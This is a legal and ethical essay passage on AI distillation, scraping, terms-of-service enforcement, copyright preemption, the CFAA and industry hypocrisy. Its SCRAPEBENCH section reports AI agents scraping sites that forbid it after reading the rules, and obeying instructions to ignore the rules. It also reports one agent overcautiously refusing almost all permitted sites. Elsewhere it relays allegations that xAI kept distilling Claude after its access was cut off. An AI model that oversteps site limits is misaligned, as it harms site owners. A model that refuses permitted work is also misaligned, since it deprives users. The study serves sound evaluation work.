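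Anthropic would have a different problem in case 7, because the customer has paid for every answer. It would have to show that it lost sales to the student model, and that the student model won those sales because of Claude's answers rather than its other training data. A website that sells licences can show a loss more easily. Reddit, a network of online forums, licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, so it can point to a fee that an unlicensed scraper didn't pay. Anthropic sells no licence to train competitors, so it has no obvious price to claim.

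A company can put a price in the contract instead. In November 2024, X began demanding $15,000 for every million posts that someone takes in a day. US courts enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure, not if it is a penalty.

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model provider had tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order, although some had suspended accounts. They think this is because the providers' legal position is weak. That is plausible, but providers may also have avoided suing because the distillers they complain about most are in China, where a US judgment is hard to collect, and because closing an account is cheaper than a lawsuit.

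### When copyright law displaces a contract

Copyright law may preempt a breach-of-contract claim even if the contract is valid and the damages are provable. Contract claims arise under state law, and the Copyright Act expressly displaces a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of material copyright covers and gives a right equivalent to copyright. To decide whether the right is equivalent, most courts ask whether the claim has an extra element, something the plaintiff must prove beyond copying, that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

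Courts disagree about whether a promise is enough. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had spent more than $10 million compiling phone listings, which nobody can own, and sold them on disc. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer version, whose licence ruled out commercial use, and put the listings online. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who accept it. This is close to case 7, where the developer also pays for unowned text and breaks a condition on its use.

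The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reached the opposite result in 2022. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics transcribed by its users, accused Google of copying the transcriptions and showing them in search results, drawing visitors away from Genius. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms, and the court held that copyright law displaced the claim. Henderson and Lemley count the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, as courts that reject the *ProCD* approach. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

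A provider might avoid this dispute because text with no human author may not be the kind of material that copyright covers, in which case the express rule would not apply. The clause in case 7 would then survive because Claude's answers have less protection than a novel.

In the X case, Judge Alsup instead applied conflict preemption to a contract. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling*, a law firm's account of the May 2024 decision, calls this groundbreaking. Under conflict preemption, a state-law claim can fail if enforcing it would obstruct the aims of federal law, even if the claim rests on a promise. X's users own their posts, but X wanted to decide who could copy them. According to Courthouse News, Alsup wrote that X would give itself "de facto copyright ownership" of the posts, and also of content that Congress had chosen not to protect. He added that X was happy to allow copying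 "so long as it gets paid". Licensing deals can therefore help a website prove damages while making its contract look more like a copyright.

*Property, intangible* (2024), a law blog, quotes Alsup's objection to "a massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning terms that users must take or leave. The scale matters because *ProCD* assumed a contract between two parties, whereas X's terms apply to hundreds of millions of people. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Technology & Marketing Law Blog, argues that other courts should follow Alsup's approach. It considers whether a contract resembles copyright largely irrelevant, and argues that judges should ask whether the contract undermines copyright policy.

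Alsup's reasoning applies fairly well to the clause on competing models. OpenAI and Anthropic also impose standard terms on enormous numbers of people to control text that Congress has left unprotected. But X tried to restrict posts that its users had made public, whereas Claude's answer is private until a customer publishes it, which the clause doesn't prevent. The clause forbids only one use, so it conflicts less with the aims of copyright than a ban on copying would.

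### Reddit v. Anthropic

In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, which only federal courts can hear. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, Anthropic wrote that Reddit's "mere labels" could not change that.

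On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she accepted that the posts were the kind of material copyright covers, but found an extra element in each of Reddit's five claims:

- **Breach of contract.** Reddit's user agreement restricts methods of access and protects its servers.
- **Unjust enrichment.** Reddit says that Anthropic got round technical safeguards.
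- **Trespass to chattels**, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case Reddit's computers. This claim also relies on the safeguards.
- **Interference with contract.** Reddit had promised its users privacy, and says that the scraping got round measures meant to protect it.
- **Unfair competition.** Reddit alleges, among other things, that Anthropic publicly claimed to obey robots.txt while ignoring it.

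Crowell & Moring's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not* (2026) says the decision suggests that preemption may not protect AI companies from such claims. That seems right, but Thompson was deciding only which court should hear the case and took Reddit's allegations as they stood, so Reddit still has to prove them. Anthropic can also argue in state court that Reddit's terms conflict with copyright policy, as Alsup held that X's terms did.

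The extra elements would help a model provider more in case 8, where false accounts involve misrepresentation and getting round safeguards, than in case 7. A customer who gives its real name, pays and stays within the usage limits has done neither, and the clause only restricts what it does with the text afterwards. A provider could reply that Thompson also accepted that Reddit's ban on scraping for commercial use was different from copyright, and that a ban on competing models similarly limits the purpose of use.

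If a victory for Anthropic had established that copyright law displaces every contract about the use of online text, AI companies would also have had trouble enforcing their own clauses against distillers, who train models on other models' outputs.

### Contracts that imitate property

Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competitors to do worse in court than clauses against harmful uses such as disinformation. They argue that a company's right to refuse to deal with someone does not let it attach any condition it likes. Antitrust courts are suspicious of a company that will deal only with people who promise not to compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to let a software maker enforce its copyright because the licence stopped customers from developing competing software for 99 years. That rule limits copyright claims, so it would not apply directly to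 a provider that has no copyright in its answers, but the policy behind it might still influence a judge.

Under antitrust law, a newspaper's refusal is easier to defend than an AI provider's. A newspaper that turns crawlers away is refusing to deal, which antitrust law rarely forbids. Courts look more closely at a provider that sells its answers on condition that the buyer not compete with it. However, an antitrust claim usually also needs evidence of market power, which may be hard to show because the leading providers compete with one another.

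Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons for many of these clauses to be unenforceable. The clauses discourage good-faith research, limit competition and create something like copyright where none should exist. They accept that providers would have fewer ways to stop harmful uses without them, but they would rather have legislatures decide which uses to ban.

*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes the same problem in contracts between AI vendors and their customers. McCabe negotiated technology deals for twenty years and was chief intellectual property counsel at Genpact, an outsourcing company. Suppose a law firm spends a year correcting an AI system's draft contracts. The agreement defines the firm's "output" as the documents, so the firm owns the drafts. But the agreement treats what the system learned from the corrections as part of the service, and leaves everything not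 mentioned to the vendor. It may also forbid the firm to use the drafts to build a competing product. McCabe calls assets like this learning "contractual derivatives". Copyright gives an author control over derivative works, such as translations, but excludes methods and systems. The vendor instead gets control over a method through the contract.

McCabe wants courts to look more closely at these contracts when they give one party exclusive control over something that copyright deliberately leaves free, but not to reject them automatically. Anthropic's clause on competing models would get this scrutiny because it limits what customers may learn from text that nobody owns. A newspaper that forbids training on its own articles has a better case because its contract adds to a right it already has. Reddit falls somewhere in between because its users own the posts.

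### When breaking terms becomes hacking

A provider that can't rely on its contract may turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren*, a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He broke police rules, but the Supreme Court held that this was not a crime under the Act because his password allowed him into that database. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether a written rule can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

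The customer in case 7 has a valid account, so the gate is open, and like Van Buren it misuses what it is allowed to see. Case 2 has no gate. hiQ, a data analytics company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles and carried on after LinkedIn wrote telling it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that copying public pages was probably not access "without authorization", even after a refusal addressed directly to the scraper.

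hiQ still lost. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban. The contract worked where the anti-hacking law had not, although the fake profiles make the result less useful against a scraper that never signs up.

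The legal position changes after a ban. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and it accessed Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power Ventures got around the block. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that it broke the Act by continuing, but said that breaching a website's terms is not enough by itself. The *Cuomo* convictions, for entering other people's credentials, support the same distinction. Sokhansanj notes that AI providers often cut off customers whose use looks like distillation. A customer that came back under a false name would be in much the same position as Power Ventures.

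A false name on a first account is harder to judge, because it may hide a breach of contract without getting the developer past a barrier. Ropes & Gray advises companies to rely mainly on contracts and technical measures for data that any logged-in user can see. But if the provider refuses users in some countries, a false location gets the developer past a barrier, and the case looks more like *Cuomo*.

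The same test protects a newspaper that uses a paywall, but one that leaves its pages open can't rely on the Act, however clearly it refuses in its terms of service.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed the Act again. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow the assistant on its site, and sued when Perplexity continued. A trial judge had found strong evidence of a violation, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The appeals court cancelled the order. It reasoned that because the user's own browser contacted Amazon, the user accessed the site and the assistant was only a tool. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects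 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

This is unlikely to help most scrapers or distillers, because their own servers send the requests. The judges also said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still face other claims. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published the post, adds that neither extreme is attractive. People would risk lawsuits in ordinary browsing if every website could make its preferences legally binding, but if none could, Amazon's clear refusal would have no legal force, and sites do need some way to stop hostile visitors.

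### What an opt-out can do

A robots.txt file can give each crawler its own instructions, telling one to stay out of the whole site and another to avoid a single folder. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a formal version in 2022. That version states that the rules do not control who may access a site.

US courts have mostly taken the same view. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't stop anyone from walking on it. The file can still matter to other kinds of claim. Reddit's unfair competition claim, for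 example, relies partly on what Anthropic told the public about obeying it.

Technical barriers get more legal protection than written terms. A California judge let YouTube creators continue a lawsuit against ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, over videos it allegedly scraped to train AI. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed some of YouTube's protections. Google's copyright claims against SerpApi, a company that copies and resells its search results, were dismissed for now. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google had not plausibly shown that the people whose content appeared in the results had authorized its barrier. A model provider would have a harder case, because the law against bypassing such barriers protects access to copyrighted works,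 and most of Claude's answers are not copyrighted.

In the EU an opt-out has more force, since it can remove the copyright exception that commercial developers rely on. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Its preamble extends this to companies that trained their models elsewhere. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, commit to obeying robots.txt. None of this helps a model provider that wants to stop distillation, because the opt-out reserves a copyright that the provider doesn't have.

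Robots.txt lists crawlers rather than uses, which is its main technical weakness. A blogger who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know which crawler does what, and some collect pages for both. Since 2025, an IETF working group has been drafting a standard vocabulary that would let a site allow search and refuse AI training whatever the crawler is called. The licensing collective that signed up Yahoo has its own format, which lets a publisher state its licence terms in robots.txt. Both are still requests, and work only if developers choose or are required to follow them.

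### How often AI agents comply

Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *SCRAPEBENCH*, tested whether AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) respect these refusals. They collected the terms and robots.txt files of 1,895 popular English-language websites and used GPT-5.2 to sort them, finding that 1,626 sites explicitly prohibited scraping. They then asked six agents to scrape each site's landing page. An agent counted as complying if it did not open a content page on a site that prohibited scraping. The table gives the percentage of those sites on which each agent complied.

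| Agent | Plain request | Links to the rules | Full text and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0 | 41.5 | 85.9 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0 | 16.6 | 85.7 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 11 | 7.9 | 59.7 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0 | 4.7 | 62.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| People | 48.9 | 57.3 | 65.1 | not tested |

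The agents usually read the rules when they had links to them, then scraped anyway. GPT-5.2 opened every site's robots.txt file and 83 per cent of the terms, but complied on only 14 per cent of the sites. Claude's 99.7 per cent in the last column was probably a reaction to the instruction to ignore the rules, because it also refused to scrape 98.5 per cent of the sites that did not prohibit scraping. The 180 human recruits each decided whether to press a button to scrape each of 15 sites. They complied more often than the agents did on a plain request, but also refused to scrape about 39 per cent of the sites they were free to scrape.

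In almost 70 per cent of the cases where an agent gave a reason for scraping a prohibited site, it had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. Of the 1,626 sites, 1,024 prohibited scraping only in their terms. Many of those terms may be browsewrap, which usually doesn't bind a visitor who never signs up, so a "violation" in this test isn't necessarily a breach of contract. The test also involved a single page, and is weak evidence of how companies run the crawlers that collect training data. It does show that a refusal written only in the terms has little effect on an agent unless someone gives it the text.

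The study could also affect European law, since the Hamburg ruling for LAION depended on whether a refusal in ordinary English was machine-readable in 2021. Imperial and colleagues checked a sample of the labels GPT-5.2 gave to websites' terms and agreed with 97.9 per cent of them. A court looking at a crawl from 2026 could reasonably conclude that a refusal in ordinary English is now machine-readable.

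### Laws that void a refusal

Some laws prevent a contract from forbidding certain uses, even if the customer clicked to accept it. The best example is a dispute between SAS Institute, a US maker of statistical software, and World Programming, a British company. World Programming bought copies of SAS's program, accepted the licence with a click, and studied how the program responded to different inputs. Without access to SAS's source code, it then wrote a competing program that could run SAS customers' code. This is probably the software case closest to distillation.

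In SAS Institute v World Programming (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect a program's functions and that a lawful user may observe, study and test a program to work out the ideas behind it. EU software law voids contract terms that prevent this. The English courts then ruled for World Programming. In the United States, a North Carolina jury found that the company had broken the licence and obtained it by fraud. The jury awarded SAS about $26 million, which was tripled under state law to $79 million, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2017. The next year the High Court in London refused to enforce the US judgment, partly because it conflicted with the EU rule.

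The US result shows that a company can sometimes prove damages when a competitor breaks a promise not to copy its product's behaviour. The European result is of limited use to a distiller because the EU rule protects someone who has the right to use a copy of a program. An API customer receives Claude's answers but no copy of Claude, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover case 7.

Singapore's exception for computational analysis covers copying works to train a model, and contracts cannot override it. The exception requires lawful access, and the law gives getting around a paywall as an example of unlawful access, so access through false credentials probably wouldn't qualify either. A newspaper in Singapore can therefore keep developers out with a paywall but not with its terms of service. The EU's exception for scientific research also overrides contracts, but its exception for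 commercial training does not.

Laws of this kind protect people's freedom to use copyrighted works, so they may not apply to text that has no copyright. The EU's Court of Justice reached that result for databases in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a price-comparison site that took flight details from Ryanair's website after accepting terms that forbade this. EU law limits how far a contract can restrict the use of a legally protected database. The court held that those limits do not apply to an unprotected database, so its owner may restrict users by contract. By the same reasoning, Singapore's law could void a newspaper's ban on training but leave Anthropic's clause in force, because the newspaper's articles have copyright and Claude's answers probably don't. Ben Thompson's proposed US law would avoid this by barring terms against distillation directly.

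## What AI companies forbid and what they do

Many AI companies forbid customers from using their products to develop competing models, but the wording varies and some companies have no such clause. DeepSeek, which OpenAI and Anthropic accuse of distilling their models, lets anyone distil its own models.

### What customers may do with outputs

OpenAI's terms of 14 March 2023 already forbade customers to use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) keep this rule for ChatGPT and also forbid customers to extract answers with a program. Under the May 2025 version of a separate contract, businesses and API customers may train on outputs in two cases: to build a model that sorts or classifies data, as long as they don't distribute or sell it, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

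The business contract also allows larger claims for breaking this rule than for other breaches. Normally neither side can claim lost profits from the other, but OpenAI can claim them from a customer that trains a competing model. Claims are capped at one year's fees unless the customer's misconduct was wilful, as deliberate distillation probably would be. OpenAI would still have to prove the loss.

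In case 9, a crawler picks up a rival's answers from public pages. OpenAI's contract defines "Output" as what the service returns to the customer's own requests, and OpenAI states that answers generated for other users are not the customer's. So the clause doesn't seem to cover a developer that trains on ChatGPT answers posted by strangers, even if the developer has an OpenAI account. A court might have applied the looser 2023 wording to anyone's answers.

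Anthropic's rules on using Claude to train AI models differ somewhat across its documents. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI model. Its *Usage Policy* bans training any AI model on outputs without prior authorization. The commercial terms are narrower, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes them as banning the training of "competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. A help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, allows customers to train tools that don't compete with Claude, such as those for sentiment analysis, search and summarization.

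The help page allows a customer to train a summarization tool on Claude's answers, but the usage policy forbids it. The help page also contradicts itself, because it prohibits using outputs as "training targets", which is how most summarization tools would learn from them.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the restriction. The first is that a model trained on Claude's answers will lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic can't see how anyone uses it. The second is that customers would be using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. The rule fits the second reason better, since it stops a rival with excellent safeguards from training on Claude's answers but lets a careless firm use them to train a search tool.

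Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid users from developing models that compete with the service or trying to extract or replicate the underlying models. ConductAtlas recorded that the ban on competing models was still in place in May 2026.

The licences of open-weight models vary much more. The table compares nine companies. The entries for xAI, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Moonshot come from the licences of open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. The last column shows which companies had signed the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice by August 2025, and so promised to obey robots.txt.

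| Company | Restricts | Permits | EU copyright chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Competing models trained on ChatGPT or API outputs | Private classifiers; any training on outputs of its open-weight gpt-oss models | Signed |
| Anthropic | Training without authorization | Non-competing tools, according to its help page | Signed |
| Google | Competing models built with the Gemini API | Distilling its open-weight Gemma models (2024 licence), if the student keeps Gemma's conditions | Signed |
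| xAI | Training other general-purpose models on Grok 2.5's outputs | Fine-tuning Grok 2.5 itself | Not signed |
| Meta | Use by companies with over 700 million monthly users, without a separate licence | Training on outputs of Llama 3.1, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Not signed |
| Mistral | Commercial use of outputs from its research-licensed models | Any training on outputs of its Apache-licensed models | Signed |
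| DeepSeek | No ban on competing models | Training other models, including by distillation | Not signed |
| Alibaba | Leaving Qwen uncredited in models trained on outputs of Qwen2.5-72B | Any training on outputs of its Apache-licensed Qwen models | Not signed |
| Moonshot | Leaving Kimi K2.5 uncredited in very large commercial products | Training on Kimi K2.5's outputs | Not signed |

Meta and Alibaba used to be stricter. The licences for Llama 2 and the first Qwen models banned using their outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped its ban in July 2024. xAI became stricter, releasing Grok-1 in 2024 under a licence with no such condition and adding one to Grok 2.5 a year later.

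Permissive licences may reflect commercial interest rather than a belief in free learning. A company that gives away its models' parameters gains little by restricting how people use the models' answers, and it benefits when other developers build on its models. OpenAI has both restrictive and permissive rules because it sells access to GPT and gives gpt-oss away.

### What they ask of websites and users

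Anthropic lists public web pages among the sources of its training data, along with datasets it gets under commercial agreements, material from users and paid workers, and the chats that users allow it to train on. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the names of their training crawlers, ClaudeBot and GPTBot, and tell site owners they can block them in robots.txt. Meta does the same for its crawler. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish much less about how they collect web pages.

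In 2023, Google created Google-Extended, a control that let sites opt out of Gemini training and still appear in search results. But Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified at a US antitrust trial in May 2025 that Google's search division could train its own AI on pages whose publishers had opted out. To stop that, a publisher had to block Google's search crawler and disappear from the results.

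X, which belongs to xAI, trains Grok on its members' public posts unless they change a setting. In June 2025 it banned developers who use its API from training large models on the same posts. X can defend this difference by saying that its members agreed to its terms but have no agreement with outside developers. That is a fair distinction, although most members probably never looked for the setting.

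OpenAI and Anthropic may both train on consumers' chats unless the consumer opts out. Even then, Anthropic may train on chats that it flags for safety review or that the user has rated. Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, promises not to use their data to improve its services unless they explicitly agree.

Bloggers and ordinary users have to object if they don't want their data used for training, while a business customer, or OpenAI or Anthropic itself, can wait to be asked for permission. The companies could argue that asking every blogger is much harder than asking OpenAI. But bargaining power explains the pattern at least as well, since a business customer can take its money elsewhere.

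Anthropic's consumer terms forbid anyone to crawl or scrape its services except as the terms allow. The repair-guide website iFixit had a similar written ban, which expressly covered training AI. In July 2024 its chief executive, Kyle Wiens, complained that Anthropic's crawler had visited the site about a million times in a day. Anthropic pointed to its instructions for blocking the crawler. iFixit said the visits stopped after it changed its robots.txt file, so Anthropic had followed that file but not the site's terms.

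Anthropic prohibits its customers from using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms". A customer who used Claude to scrape iFixit in 2024, as Anthropic's own crawler did, could have broken this policy. The policy appears in a section on fraudulent and abusive practices, so it might only concern fraud, but its wording is not limited to fraud.

### The record of practice

Researchers at Stanford were among the first to distil a commercial chatbot openly. In March 2023 they took 175 example tasks that people had written for another research group's earlier project, had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 more with answers, and used these to fine-tune Meta's smallest LLaMA model into a model called Alpaca. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. The researchers said that Alpaca was for academic use only, partly to comply with OpenAI's terms, which prohibited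 competing models. OpenAI had not given them permission for the distillation.

A few weeks later, a team led by researchers at Berkeley released Vicuna. They fine-tuned a larger LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Training cost around $300. This was close to case 9, except that the team chose the site because it contained ChatGPT's answers. The team limited its model to non-commercial use and cited OpenAI's terms.

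Google allegedly used the same website. In March 2023 the technology publication The Information reported that Jacob Devlin, a leading Google researcher, had resigned after warning executives that the company was training its chatbot Bard on ShareGPT conversations. According to the report, Google stopped after the warning. Google denied that it had trained Bard on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT. Nobody has publicly settled the question.

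DeepSeek has admitted to much less. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers wrote that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-R1's base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the model might have learned from them indirectly. They said this was not deliberate. If so, this was case 9, which almost any developer crawling the web after 2022 would find hard to avoid. The admission does not answer the charge that DeepSeek used false accounts to query Claude.

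The clearest admission by a US company came from Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, during his lawsuit against OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models to Train Its Own* reports that on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk under cross-examination whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk answered that AI companies generally do, and when Savitt took that as a yes, Musk replied "Partly". Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far.

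Musk did not say how many answers xAI got or how it got them, so it could have bought them openly, as in case 7, or done something worse. TechRound also reports that when Musk was next asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way, he said it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Validation could mean comparing test scores, which isn't distillation, or having GPT grade a model's answers during training, which is.

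Musk's testimony is good evidence about xAI, because the admission was against its interests, but weak evidence about other companies. He named none, and someone admitting to a practice has reason to say that others do it too. Sokhansanj relies on the testimony to compare the three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's total may have been close to what Musk described as normal. That is possible, but Musk gave no figure for comparison, and a normal quantity would not excuse the false accounts.

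xAI has also been accused of distilling Claude. InternetUA's *xAI Ілона Маска під підозрами у використанні даних Claude від Anthropic* (2026) relays press reports that xAI trained coding models on Claude's answers for several months and continued by other routes after Anthropic cut off xAI's API access in January 2026. If so, xAI got around a block, which is the more serious part of case 8. InternetUA warns against firm conclusions without technical details.

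Six months earlier, on 1 August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to its API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Both companies acknowledged the withdrawal, but the breach is Anthropic's allegation, and the public accounts don't establish that OpenAI trained a model on Claude's answers.

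Cursor, a US company that makes an AI coding tool, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. After a user noticed a clue in the model's name, Cursor acknowledged the source, and one of its founders said it should have done so at launch. Moonshot confirmed that the use was authorized through a commercial arrangement with a company that hosted the model. Building on a model's parameters, as Cursor did, takes far more from it than distillation does. Cursor's failure to credit Kimi was awkward, but nobody called the use theft, because Moonshot had permitted it.

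Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's library of pirated books infringed copyright. Other claims about how AI companies have used human writing are allegations. In April 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, although YouTube's terms forbade it, and that Google had also trained on transcripts of its users' videos. The newspaper was suing OpenAI at the time, which is a reason for caution but not for dismissing the report, since it drew on people inside the companies.

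xAI is therefore the one company in the table known by its own admission to have distilled a rival while restricting what others may train on its outputs. Against OpenAI and Anthropic, critics have to compare distillation with scraping, and the two may not be the same wrong.

### Whether hypocrisy makes the rule false

Anthropic answered critics who made that comparison on X in February 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic called distillation legitimate when it follows the rules for licensed, open-source technology, but that this did not persuade the critics.

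The charge of hypocrisy can mean that Anthropic's rule is false, that Anthropic has no standing to blame anyone for breaking it, or that Anthropic doesn't believe it. Each needs different evidence, and people who make the charge often switch from one claim to another.

A rule may be right even if the people who invoke it break it themselves. In February 2026 Musk accused Anthropic on X of stealing training data on a massive scale. Two months later he admitted that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. His admission doesn't make the accusation false, and Judge Alsup had already found that Anthropic took millions of books from pirate sites. Likewise, if it is wrong to open accounts under false names, it is still wrong when the victim is a company with a pirated library.

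A common practice can weaken a rule against it if everyone expects the practice. Bluffing in poker is not dishonest, because every player expects it. If AI companies all distilled each other and knew it, a clause against distillation might be a formality, and a customer who ignored it would wrong the provider much less. Musk's remark about standard practice hints at this defence. But Anthropic closed OpenAI's account over distillation, which a company that accepted the practice would not do. Distillation may be common even though providers object to it.

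### Who may blame

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked when someone is in a position to condemn, using the example of an Israeli ambassador who condemned Palestinian terrorism. A person accused of a wrong can deny doing it or deny that it was wrong. Cohen focused on a third response, which challenges the critic's right to condemn without disputing the criticism itself. The accused can say that the critic has done something similar or worse, or that the critic shares responsibility for the act, perhaps by leaving the accused no better option.

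A Chinese laboratory that lied to get Claude's answers can defend itself in two ways. It can point to Anthropic's pirated books, or it can say that it had no honest way to buy the answers because Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China. The second defense is weak. Anthropic has no duty to supply a competitor, and its refusal did not force the laboratory to lie, since the laboratory could have trained on open-weight models or written its own data.

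The first reply depends on how similar the two acts are. Patrick Todd offers a test in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), arguing that people lose the standing to blame when they aren't committed to the values that would condemn the act. Past wrongdoing does not remove that standing permanently. A reformed thief can blame another thief, but someone who still steals whenever it is convenient can't.

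The answer then depends on which value Anthropic appeals to. If the complaint is that the laboratories lied to get access, Anthropic's scraping of open pages is irrelevant. Its use of pirated books is more relevant, but downloading from a shadow library requires no false name. Reddit alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to obey robots.txt while ignoring it. If Reddit proved this, it would be much more damaging, because Anthropic would have been deceptive about its access to data.

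If the complaint is that the laboratories are profiting from other people's work without paying, Anthropic is in a much worse position. It still defends training on unlicensed text as fair use, so it can't claim to have reformed. Its deal with the Associated Press is some evidence of a change. The $1.5 billion settlement is weaker evidence, because a company facing ruinous damages would settle whatever it believed. OpenAI has the same difficulty when it accuses DeepSeek of free-riding. It has licensed far more text than Anthropic, but it is also defending its unlicensed training in court.

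On Todd's view, then, a company can have standing to blame a laboratory for fraud but not for free-riding. This gives companies a reason to complain only about false accounts, which the access view already supports on other grounds.

Some writers on hypocrisy think that people who blame others while exempting themselves lose the standing to do so, because they treat others as lesser people. This explains why the defaults for websites and users are so irritating. A blogger has to find the right line to put in robots.txt, and Anthropic expects a written request. But the argument from equality has to allow for relevant differences, and a defender of the companies would say that a paying customer's promise is one.

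Anthropic could still enforce its contract if it lost the standing to blame others, because courts enforce agreements for people who behave badly elsewhere. US judges can refuse a court order to a claimant with "unclean hands", but the misconduct usually has to relate directly to the claim. Pirating novels would therefore probably not prevent Anthropic from getting an order against a customer who used false accounts. A novelist who has never trained a model could also still condemn both Anthropic for pirating books and DeepSeek for using false accounts.

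### Whether the accuser is sincere

The best test of whether a company sincerely believes in its rule is whether it follows the rule when doing so hurts its business. Anthropic kept its crawler out of iFixit once the site changed its robots.txt file, but it lost little by complying. Google let publishers refuse Gemini training but kept using their pages for its search AI, which suggests that its respect for a refusal had commercial limits. Sincerity is less of a question for Anthropic's clause on competing models, because Anthropic says openly that it wants to stop customers from building competitors, and a company can sincerely defend its own interests.

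An accuser's sincerity matters more when the accuser is also the only witness, as Anthropic is in its charges against the Chinese laboratories. Someone who suspects that Anthropic changes its principles to suit its business has reason to want its account records checked, as Fedasiuk proposes. That suspicion lowers confidence in the accusation until someone checks them, but it doesn't affect whether using false accounts would be wrong if the records are accurate.

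The charge of hypocrisy is most useful when critics apply the accuser's own rule to the accuser. Anthropic's reply to its critics in February 2026 implied that a developer should follow the conditions a source sets. iFixit's written terms forbade training. Anthropic can say that those terms didn't bind a visitor who never accepted them, and it may well be right about the law. But then it is relying on the customer's agreement to the terms, and it has to give up the broader claim that a source's conditions deserve respect in themselves.

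## What harm distillation and scraping each do

Scraping a website against its written refusal and distilling an AI company's model against its written refusal may be the same wrong but cause very different harm. Some people who object to distillation but tolerate scraping therefore appeal to consequences. The article in Just Security bases its case for sanctions on US national security, not on "any claim of commercial innocence" by US laboratories. On this view, the harm other people suffer once the new model exists matters far more than who owns Claude's answers or whether the developer gave its real name.

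### Four harms

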